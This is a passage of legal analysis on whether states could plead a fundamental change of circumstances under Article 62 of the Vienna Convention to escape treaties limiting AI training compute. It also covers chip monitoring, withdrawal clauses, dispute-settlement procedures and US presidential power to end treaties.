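The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls leftover obligations like these "jurisprudential space junk" in *Jurisprudential space junk*, a chapter on treaties and new technologies. They do little harm while everyone agrees that they are dead. An AI breakthrough could leave behind obligations that the leading state considers dead but its rivals still rely on, and disuse would not release that state from them.

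## An AI breakthrough and a treaty that limits AI

A state that wants to leave an older treaty can at least argue that its negotiators never thought about advanced AI. That argument would be hard to make about a treaty that limits AI, because governments would sign one to prevent or control a breakthrough. No such treaty is in force, though published proposals show what one might contain. No court has applied Article 62 to a treaty of this kind, so most conclusions about a plea have to be inferred from the rulings on fishing, dams and trade.

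### Two designs and their exits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. It uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody yet knows how to build such AI safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and nearly every other country would be expected to join.

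The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and caps further training of older models at 10²³. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. In 2025, between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the main cap, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

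Parties would also have to put every large group of AI chips in a monitored facility. "Large" means more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could change all of this by consensus, and the other parties would have no vote. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the caps at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

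Article XV of the draft gives the treaty unlimited duration and lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. This formula comes from older arms treaties, but the draft adds consequences for leaving. During the notice period, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

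That last provision is weaker than it looks, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has left it. A strike on such a state would have to be lawful under the UN Charter. The draft relies on self-defence, including pre-emptive action, which most states accept only against an imminent threat.

Finke proposes a much easier exit from a treaty with a similar compute cap. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Until then, a party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

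Scher and colleagues' notice period is meant to give the remaining parties time to make sure that the departing state can't build dangerous AI, while Finke's is meant to give the departing state time to respond if an outsider starts catching up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that had to wait twelve months to leave might still be bound when an outsider's new data centre was running. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

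A strict exit clause gives states more reason to invoke Article 62. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a successful plea might free a state after the usual three months for objections instead of twelve. The state would also argue that it could keep its chips, because the duty to give them up applies only to withdrawals under Article XV. The other parties would answer that the duty applies to "the withdrawing state", and that Article 62 also covers withdrawing. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to impose duties that continue after a state leaves, so drafters could settle the point by naming Article 62 in the exit clause.

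### The AI treaties that exist

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, would bind its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use or regulate AI. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would not restrain a breakthrough. Any party may leave at any time without giving reasons, and a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

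The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union had ratified the convention, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May.

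A second agreement would create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed it on 16 July (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). China describes the organization's work as practical partnerships and help for poorer countries, not limits on AI. A member that wanted to leave would have to follow the agreement's own terms or, if it had none, satisfy Article 56.

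Talks on autonomous weapons have produced even less. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Geneva meeting ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028.

### A fixed cap and better algorithms

A cap on computation does not cap capability, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations, and the parties sign it believing that a system able to do AI research by itself would take 10²⁷. Without the treaty, one of them could afford a run of 10²⁶. Algorithms then improve tenfold, so reaching the same capability takes a tenth as many operations.

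| | At signing | After the tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run the treaty allows | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Operations the same result would have taken at signing | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| How far that falls short of the dangerous system | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| What the party could do without the treaty | Fall ten times short of the system | Build the system |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the tenfold improvement would take a little over two years. Scher and colleagues propose limits on research to slow this down, but accept that some progress may be impossible to stop. Finke proposes only the compute cap and assumes that AI will keep improving under it.

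The party's duty has not changed. It promised not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and keeping that promise is exactly as hard as before. The treaty now protects the party less, because the models it permits are closer to the dangerous level. But Article 62 concerns the obligations a party still has to perform, not the protection it receives.

The party's best argument is that the cap now makes it give up much more than it did at signing. It then gave up a better version of existing AI, but it now gives up a system that could take over much of its research and perhaps give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. In the Danube case, the ICJ considered whether profits had fallen enough to transform Hungary's obligations, so economic consequences can be relevant. A court could say that a state which gives up so much has an essentially different burden from the one it accepted.

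Allowing a state to leave a treaty because of the size of the gain it forgoes would be dangerous for any ban. Governments prohibit a technology because somebody will want it, and the temptation usually grows as the technology improves. Under such a rule, a ban on chemical weapons would weaken each time a chemist invented a more effective poison. The better view is that a growing temptation to break a treaty does not change the obligations under it.

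The duty to monitor chips could change far more. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same control over capability. After a tenfold improvement, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to 1.6, and after a hundredfold improvement to 0.16, which a powerful gaming computer could reach. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued at its past rate, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

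A government that had agreed to inspect data centres might then have to inspect people's homes. This would radically transform the *extent* of its obligation, much like the thousandfold growth in foreign accounting under a trade commitment. But it would happen only if the treaty's bodies lowered the limit, using a power that every party had accepted. The United States and China could each veto a lower limit, but a smaller party could not, so it would have the strongest case. It would still have to show that nobody had foreseen the problem.

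### Did the parties foresee it?

The treaty itself would be the main evidence against the plea. In the draft's preamble, the parties say they are "alarmed" by the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. In Article I they accept that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Other articles provide for regular tests of new models, revised caps and a review conference every three years. In the Danube judgment, the court treated a few general clauses on water, nature and fish as evidence that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had environmental change in view, and the draft's clauses on AI are far more specific.

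Governments have also acknowledged rapid change in AI outside treaties that limit it. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention refers to "accelerating developments" and the "profound changes" AI brings. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called on countries to adopt AI safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

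Experts have been more explicit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, with median dates from 2028 to 2033. Article 62 concerns what *the parties* foresaw, not what experts did, but a government that received such forecasts during the negotiations would have trouble claiming that it had never considered these possibilities.

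The opposing argument is that people expected progress, but not this much. Scher and colleagues call the rate of progress "volatile and uncertain", and point out that in five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. A government could say that it had prepared for steady progress, not a sudden jump. Iceland might have made the same argument about a tenfold increase in each trawler's catch.

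The same uncertainty about the pace of AI progress also helps the case against withdrawal. Scher and colleagues, for example, have already warned that AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A government that knew the pace was hard to predict would have to explain why it had relied on steady progress.

Scher and colleagues also discuss sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. They write that another jump might come with little warning, and that a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips. Negotiators who had read this could not easily claim that they had foreseen only gradual change.

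The plea would be stronger if the treaty recorded a precise assumption. For example, an annex might say that the parties chose the cap because they expected algorithms to improve about threefold a year. If algorithms then improved a thousandfold in one year, the state could show both the shared assumption and how badly it had failed. That might be enough on Kolb's reading, under which the plea is barred only if the parties actually foresaw the change. But in the Danube judgment, the ICJ did not require the two governments to have foreseen the details. On present authority, an AI breakthrough would probably count as foreseen, even if it came faster than anyone had predicted.

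### A breakthrough through secret cheating

A party hides 50,000 H100 chips from the inspectors and spends about two months training a model on them, using 10²⁶ operations. The model is far better than anything its rivals have. The government then announces that the balance of power has changed and the treaty has lost its basis.

It is settled law that a state cannot invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties over a change that results from its own breach. A state that achieved an AI breakthrough by violating the treaty therefore could not use the breakthrough as a ground for leaving, even if it met every other condition. It would have to keep to the treaty, give proper notice of withdrawal or commit a further breach.

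Its lawyers would therefore try to argue that the breach did not cause the breakthrough. They might say the decisive idea came from a small, lawful experiment and the hidden run only confirmed it. The bar requires a causal link, as it did with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that link could be difficult to prove. Under the draft, the inspectors would have records of declared runs above 10²² operations but not of smaller ones. A court might still infer the link if the party had concealed the evidence.

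A government might also blame a private company. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders and not to permit anyone there to exceed the cap. On a literal reading, a company's secret training run above the cap would put the state in breach even if officials didn't know about it. A treaty that required only reasonable efforts would leave more room for the plea, because a careful government could argue that it had complied.

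Article 60 gives the innocent parties a better option than Article 62. Each could suspend the treaty for itself under the provision designed for cheating on disarmament. Secretly building the system that the treaty bans would almost certainly fall under that provision.

### A breakthrough within the rules

A party could more easily make a breakthrough lawfully under Finke's proposal than under the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the treaty limits only computation, a party may improve its algorithms as much as it likes. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts that research and requires larger training runs to use approved techniques. But it allows exceptions above the cap for uses such as medicine, and a medical model might turn out to have much broader abilities. Scher and colleagues also mention that a new way of prompting might greatly improve an old model's performance. The draft's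 definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out prompting, so such a discovery might be lawful.

A party that makes such a discovery may want to exceed the cap to exploit it. The own-breach exclusion does not apply, because the state caused the change without breaking an obligation, like the farming country that industrializes in Milan Bartoš's example. The state can therefore plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but the plea should fail.

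The parties agreed to the treaty because they feared what powerful AI might do, and a breakthrough confirms that fear. On Roberto Ago's test, they would still have made the treaty if they had known the breakthrough was coming, and would probably have set a lower cap. The breakthrough also leaves the leading AI state's duty the same, though it changes how much that state could gain from leaving.

Its rivals have a somewhat better argument. They accepted a cap on computation as a substitute for a cap on capability because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If a model within the cap can do what the treaty was meant to prevent, the substitute has failed. They can cite the commentary by Scher and colleagues, who state openly that computation is only a proxy for capability.

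Under the treaty, the remedy is to lower the cap. This requires the Council's agreement, and if the leading AI state is the United States or China, it can veto the change after thirty days. The rivals could then adapt Raza Ali's argument about the Energy Charter Treaty, that a state may turn to Article 62 if it has tried the treaty's own procedure without success within a reasonable time. Stalled talks did not help Hungary, however, and it would also count against the rivals that their obligations were still exactly what they had promised. Withdrawal would be legally safer, but they would lose their chips under Article XV.

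### Falling behind

A party that keeps to the same cap as its rivals can still fall behind if it has weaker algorithms or fewer chips. The draft limits the training of new models but lets parties keep running old ones under supervision, so a country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. The weaker party might then argue that it agreed to the treaty only because the two sides were roughly equal.

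China would first have to show that the two countries were equal in AI when they signed. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That is arguably close to parity, but China could not claim to have lost an equality that never existed. The United States would have trouble claiming instead that its lead was the basis of the treaty, because Scher and colleagues list giving up that lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

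It would also have to show that the other parties shared this basis. The draft's preamble mentions human extinction but not a balance between states. The best evidence for parity is the Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, but an equal vote does not guarantee equal technology. Most of the other parties would have joined without expecting to match either of them.

On this text, the plea fails. It would have a better chance under a treaty whose terms set a balance, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the relative strength of five navies. If an AI treaty capped two countries at the same number of chips and its preamble stated that stability depended on equality, a court could find that equality was an essential basis of their consent. A state making the plea would still have to show that the breakthrough had transformed its own obligations. A country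 that has fallen behind has the same cap as before, and it may need the treaty more, because without a cap its stronger rival could pull further ahead.

### An outsider nears the frontier

Finke suggests that a likely case for Article 62 is one where a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing better AI than the parties. For example, if the NATO countries and China had accepted a cap on the size of training runs, a country that refused to join and used to be years behind might buy enough chips to match their largest permitted run and start building a data centre for a bigger one.

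The essential basis of consent is much easier to show here. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, because any that did not stop would continue towards superintelligence. If the parties had known that an outsider would soon overtake them, many would not have accepted the same treaty. All the parties also shared the assumption that no outsider would do so, which was not true of a belief in parity or of Ukraine's reliance on peace with Russia when it joined the landmine ban.

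The parties' obligations are harder to bring within the rule because each party must still stay below the same cap. A state invoking the rule would have to argue that holding back has become an essentially different burden now that an outsider is racing ahead, or that the cap has lost its point because it no longer prevents superintelligence. The European Court accepted something like the second argument in *Racke*, but only after asking whether the Council had made an obvious mistake. The danger to the parties would be much greater than in *Racke*, where the cost of Yugoslav wine was at stake, and a court might be reluctant to tell a government that it must accept defeat. But to release the state from the treaty, the court would have to go further than the ICJ has so far.

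The requirement that the change was unforeseen is the larger obstacle under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft denies outsiders access to AI chips, encourages parties to gather intelligence about them and allows action against an outsider that tries to build superintelligence. It therefore provides specifically for the event on which the plea would rely. Under Schwelb's distinction between specific and vague clauses, such provisions exclude Article 62. They also give the parties a way to respond by stopping the outsider instead of joining the race.

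Finke mentions Article 62 while discussing a treaty with no rules on how it ends. The plea is much stronger there, because no withdrawal clause or provision on outsiders would show what the parties foresaw. A state could argue it, and it would probably be the best case a state could make during a real race. But Finke quotes the conditions without applying each of them, and so suggests the plea without showing that it would succeed.

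A state in this position might prefer to suspend the treaty, which sounds more cautious than leaving it. Roosevelt's suspension could be reversed, since ships could go back to their load lines after the war. A party that trained superintelligence during a suspension could not undo the training afterwards. The Vienna Convention forbids parties to obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty, and creating what the treaty exists to prevent would surely obstruct it. Suspension might lawfully cover preparations, such as building a data centre, but it is a poor legal basis for the training run.

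### Safety is solved

In the most hopeful case, researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely, so the danger that prompted the treaty disappears. One party then wants to lift the cap, but another refuses.

The state that wants to leave can easily identify the essential basis of consent, because the parties said in the preamble that they feared AI that nobody could control. Under Ago's test, few of them would have signed if that problem had already been solved. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would also give governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. If negotiators wrote those reasons into the treaty, solving the safety problem would remove only part of the basis of consent.

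The parties also foresaw this change, and hoped for it. The draft's title describes superintelligence as "premature", and its preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the limits, including years of successful safety work and an established expert consensus that the methods are effective. Finke proposes that the new organization turn such ideas into agreed conditions. A state cannot easily argue that a change was unforeseen if the treaty was meant to last until that change happened.

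The cap would be no more burdensome than before, but it would have become pointless. Loss of purpose helped the European Community in *Racke*. It also spared Hungary from building the Nagymaros dam, though Hungary remained bound by the treaty. A court that followed the Hungarian case would keep the treaty in force and tell the parties to negotiate a higher cap in good faith.

The plea would therefore probably fail, although the cap would be hard to defend if everyone agreed that the danger had passed. But governments may disagree about that. The one that announces a solution is likely to be the one that wants to build the system, and its rivals may deny that the solution works because they would lose the race that follows. Finke warns that someone might spend heavily to keep a treaty in place even after AI had become safe. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has no end date, either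 the United States or China could keep the treaty in place with a single veto. Finke's five-year term prevents this, but the limits could expire while the danger remains.

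## Who would judge the plea of a leading AI state

Probably no court would judge the plea. If the United States, China or Russia led the world in AI and pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could rule on the plea only with that state's consent. Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention set out a procedure for such disputes, but none of the three powers has accepted the whole procedure.

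### Notice, objection and conciliation

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) describes this plea as especially dangerous to treaties, because whether it is justified nearly always depends on disputed facts. Some members of the Commission wanted the ICJ to decide every case that the parties could not settle themselves. Others thought this unrealistic, since recent conventions on the law of the sea and on diplomatic relations did not provide for compulsory jurisdiction. The Commission settled for a procedure of notice and objection, and the Vienna conference added conciliation.

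Under Article 65, a state that makes the plea must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do with the treaty and why. They have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects, the state may go ahead. If one does, the parties must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means.

If the parties find no solution within twelve months of the objection, Article 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any of them ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators, and the four choose a chairman. The commission must report within a year of its formation, but its findings on the facts and the law are only recommendations. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice under Article 66 only if it concerns peremptory rules, such as a claim that a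 treaty is void because it permits aggression.

Governments have shown little interest in the conciliation system. Every UN member may nominate two people to a standing list, and three of the five conciliators in any dispute must come from it. The list published by the United Nations has four names, two German and two Dutch.

Under Article 67, a state that completes these steps must still send the other parties a formal document ending the treaty. The Commission insisted on this because governments had sometimes, in moments of tension, announced an exit in a public statement that wasn't addressed to the other state. Under Article 68, a state can withdraw its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. Some governments questioned this, since a notice period is meant to let the other parties prepare, but the Commission preferred to make it easy to back down. A leading AI state could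 therefore give notice, bargain for better terms and then cancel the notice without breaking the treaty.

The Convention has no rule for what happens if a party rejects the conciliators' report. The Commission's draft had a similar gap, and the Commission said each government would have to "appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands". It avoided a firmer rule because requiring consent to end a treaty would let the objecting state control the outcome, while allowing a state to end it by declaration would give that control to the state making the plea.

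### Where the three powers stand

| | Vienna Convention | Conciliation under Article 66 | Advance acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 1970, never ratified | Not bound | Ended |
| China | Joined in 1997 | Rejected by reservation | None |
| Russia | Joined in 1986, as the Soviet Union | Only if every party to the dispute consents | None |

The United States has not joined the Convention, but it has defended this procedure. When Syria joined but refused compulsory conciliation, the American government objected in 1971 that this undermined "the principle of impartial settlement of disputes" about ending treaties. A rival could quote that objection if an American president refused conciliation, but could not force the president to accept.

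The Soviet reservation, which Russia inherited, rejects not only conciliation but also Article 45(b), under which a state loses the plea if it learns of the change and then acquiesces in the treaty. Russia would therefore dispute any argument that it had waited too long, as the Permanent Court found in 1932 that France had. Ukraine made the same reservations, so the governments that objected to its suspension of the landmine ban could not force it into conciliation either.

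Britain responded unusually to the Soviet Union's reservation in 1987, saying that the Vienna conference had accepted the newer rules in Part V of the Convention, which contains Articles 60 to 68, only because Article 66 came with them. It therefore does not regard any of Part V as applying between itself and Russia. It said it would treat later reservations of this kind the same way, which would include China's. Japan took a similar position towards the Soviet Union. In a dispute between Britain and Russia, the rule in Article 62 would therefore apply only as customary law, and neither state would have to observe the Convention's three-month wait.

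The Convention also covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them. The UN Charter and the Non-Proliferation Treaty predate its entry into force, so customary law would govern any state's plea about either.

A state can also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, for disputes with other states that have done the same. Seventy-five states had done so by March 2026, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*. The newest was Iceland, which had refused to appear before the Court in 1972. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists a current acceptance from only one of the Security Council's five permanent members, Britain. The United States ended its acceptance after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s. Britain could not use its acceptance to sue the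 United States, China or Russia, because both sides must have accepted.

The Court could still hear the case if the parties consented in some other way. The treaty might provide for disputes to go to the Court, as the 1961 Notes between Britain and Iceland did, or the parties might agree to submit the dispute, as Hungary and Slovakia did. The UN General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the leading state's agreement, but the opinion would not be binding.

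### What customary law requires

Customary law would govern many of these pleas, so it matters how much of the Convention's procedure is also custom. The ICJ emphasized good faith in the Danube case, and the European Court stressed in *Racke* that the Convention's specific steps are not custom. Both rulings fit Robert Kolb's view, in his Lieber Institute article, that a state must at least consult the other parties.

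The United States would probably have to give notice with reasons and negotiate in good faith before it acts, but it probably wouldn't have to wait exactly three months or accept conciliation. American officials would find it hard to deny the duty to consult, because the United States has called the Convention's rules on ending and suspending treaties generally consistent with accepted principles of international law. That statement appears in The ALI Adviser's *Authority to Suspend, Terminate, or Withdraw from Treaties*, which reproduces a draft section of the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law.

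### Who decides in Washington

According to the same section, established practice allows the president to suspend or end a treaty for the United States, either under the treaty's terms or on grounds that international law provides. The commentary lists a fundamental change of circumstances among those grounds. The third Restatement, of 1987, expressly gave the president the power to determine that later events justified leaving. The president alone could therefore decide both that AI had changed the circumstances of a treaty and that the United States would stop observing it.

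That decision would not settle the matter under international law, which, according to the section's second paragraph, determines whether the president's act changes American obligations. The act could therefore be constitutional and still breach the treaty.

US presidents have not always had the power in practice to end treaties alone. Curtis Bradley, a law professor who helped draft the Restatement, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III* that nineteenth-century presidents generally sought approval from Congress or the Senate, and that acting alone became normal only under Franklin Roosevelt. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who held the power. Presidents have ended dozens of treaties alone since then.

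This history supports withdrawal under a treaty's own clause more than withdrawal based on a disputed plea. In a 2018 memorandum that Bradley quotes, the Justice Department found no serious doubt that a president may end a treaty "in accordance with its terms". Bradley considers the president's wider power to leave treaties settled, at least where international law allows the exit. International law does not allow it if the plea is unfounded. Yoo and Delahunty would give the president more freedom, because they thought in 2001 that a suspension need not comply with international law.

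Bradley also believes that Congress could restrict the power by statute, and that the Senate could do so by attaching a condition to its approval of a treaty. The Justice Department has disagreed in recent years. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that Congress should take part in leaving an agreement as much as it did in joining it. If the Senate considers an AI treaty, it could require its consent before any plea of changed circumstances. A president might contest the condition, but it would give a legal challenge a stronger basis than the 1979 lawsuit had.

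### Thirty-one months

The Convention's procedure is slow compared with AI progress. The table covers a case in which a rival objects on the last day of a three-month notice period, talks fail, and each round of appointments to the conciliation commission takes the full sixty days allowed. Its last column uses the 2024 estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, of a threefold fall each year.

| Stage | Months after notice | Fall in the computation needed |
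|---|---|---|
| Last day to object | 3 | 1.3-fold |
| A party may request conciliation | 15 | 4-fold |
| Commission complete | About 19 | Nearly 6-fold |
| Report due | About 31 | 17-fold |

A training run that needed 17,000 chips when the state gave notice might need only 1,000 by the time the conciliators reported. The facts in dispute would have changed again, and they would have changed more if AI speeds up AI research.

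The delay is hardest on a state that follows the rules, since it may lose its lead while it waits. A state that began a banned training run on the day it gave notice could finish in two or three months, before the other parties had finished objecting.

"Special urgency" could shorten the wait, but neither the Convention nor the Commission's commentary defines it. A state would have the strongest case for urgency if a country outside the treaty were about to finish a data centre large enough to put that country ahead of all the parties. A state that was already ahead would find urgency harder to show, because three more months under the treaty would do it little harm.

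Even a good claim of urgency would save the state very little time under the Convention. The exception shortens only the period for objections, which must still be reasonable according to the Commission's commentary. If a rival objected after a week, the same twelve months of talks would follow, so the whole timetable would shrink from about thirty-one months to twenty-eight. Under customary law, which sets no fixed period, urgency might justify a much shorter consultation.

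A state may also make the plea late. Article 65(5) allows it to give notice in reply when another party demands that it perform the treaty or alleges a breach. The Commission had in mind a government that first raised the ground in response to a complaint, perhaps before a tribunal. A leading AI state could exploit this by training first and making the plea only when others found out. The late notice would preserve its right to argue the point, but the state would still have to meet the conditions of Article 62, and its own breach might disqualify it.

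### The cost of an unfounded plea

If the plea is unfounded, the treaty stays in force. Giving notice does not violate it, but the state breaches it as soon as it stops complying. Under the law of state responsibility, the state must then end the violation and make full reparation. These duties are difficult to apply to an AI system that the state has already trained, because deleting the model would not erase what its researchers learned from building it.

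An unfounded repudiation is a material breach, so the other parties could use their rights under Article 60. They could also take countermeasures, as the United States did over New START. Countermeasures may not involve force, and Britain noted in its 1987 statement that customary law requires them to be "reasonable and in proportion to the breach". Governments can also stop selling chips or chipmaking equipment to the state where no treaty requires them to trade.

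These remedies are not very attractive to rivals that have already fallen behind. Suspending a cap on training would let them exceed it too, but the other side would have a head start. Countermeasures are meant to leave the state that breaches the treaty worse off, but a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI may accept those losses.

### Is the plea self-judging in practice?

A plea is self-judging if the state that makes it also decides whether it is valid. No state has that right under the Vienna Convention or customary law, but without a compulsory judge, a powerful state may still decide for itself in practice. In 2007, for example, Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The United States never recognized the suspension, but Lewis observes that this made no material difference to what Russia did. The Security Council is a poor substitute for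 a court because the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

The duty to give reasons and the right to object still have some effect. Under Article 65, a state may go ahead if no other party objects, but a single objection keeps the dispute open and protects the objector from a later claim that it agreed. Critics can also test written reasons, as they could with Russia's when it suspended New START. A state that claims its lead in AI has ended one treaty also gives its rivals an argument for leaving treaties that the state wants to keep.

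How far this restrains a government depends on whether it needs other states' cooperation. Roosevelt's overloaded tankers had to enter foreign ports, so other governments' consent mattered. A country that used the plea to shut out foreign AI accountants would risk retaliation against its exports. But a government that wants to train a banned system on its own chips in its own territory doesn't need anyone else to accept its legal argument. Under a treaty that bans such training, each government is close to being the judge of its own plea, unless inspectors control the chips or the treaty names a court to decide disputes.

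An AI treaty could name a court to hear disputes even if its parties had rejected Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, because Article 65 leaves other agreements on settling disputes intact. The court might be too slow. The International Court of Justice took almost ten months just to decide that it could hear Britain's case against Iceland. It can act faster in an emergency, and in the same case it ordered interim measures 29 days after Britain asked for them, but Iceland disregarded the order within weeks.
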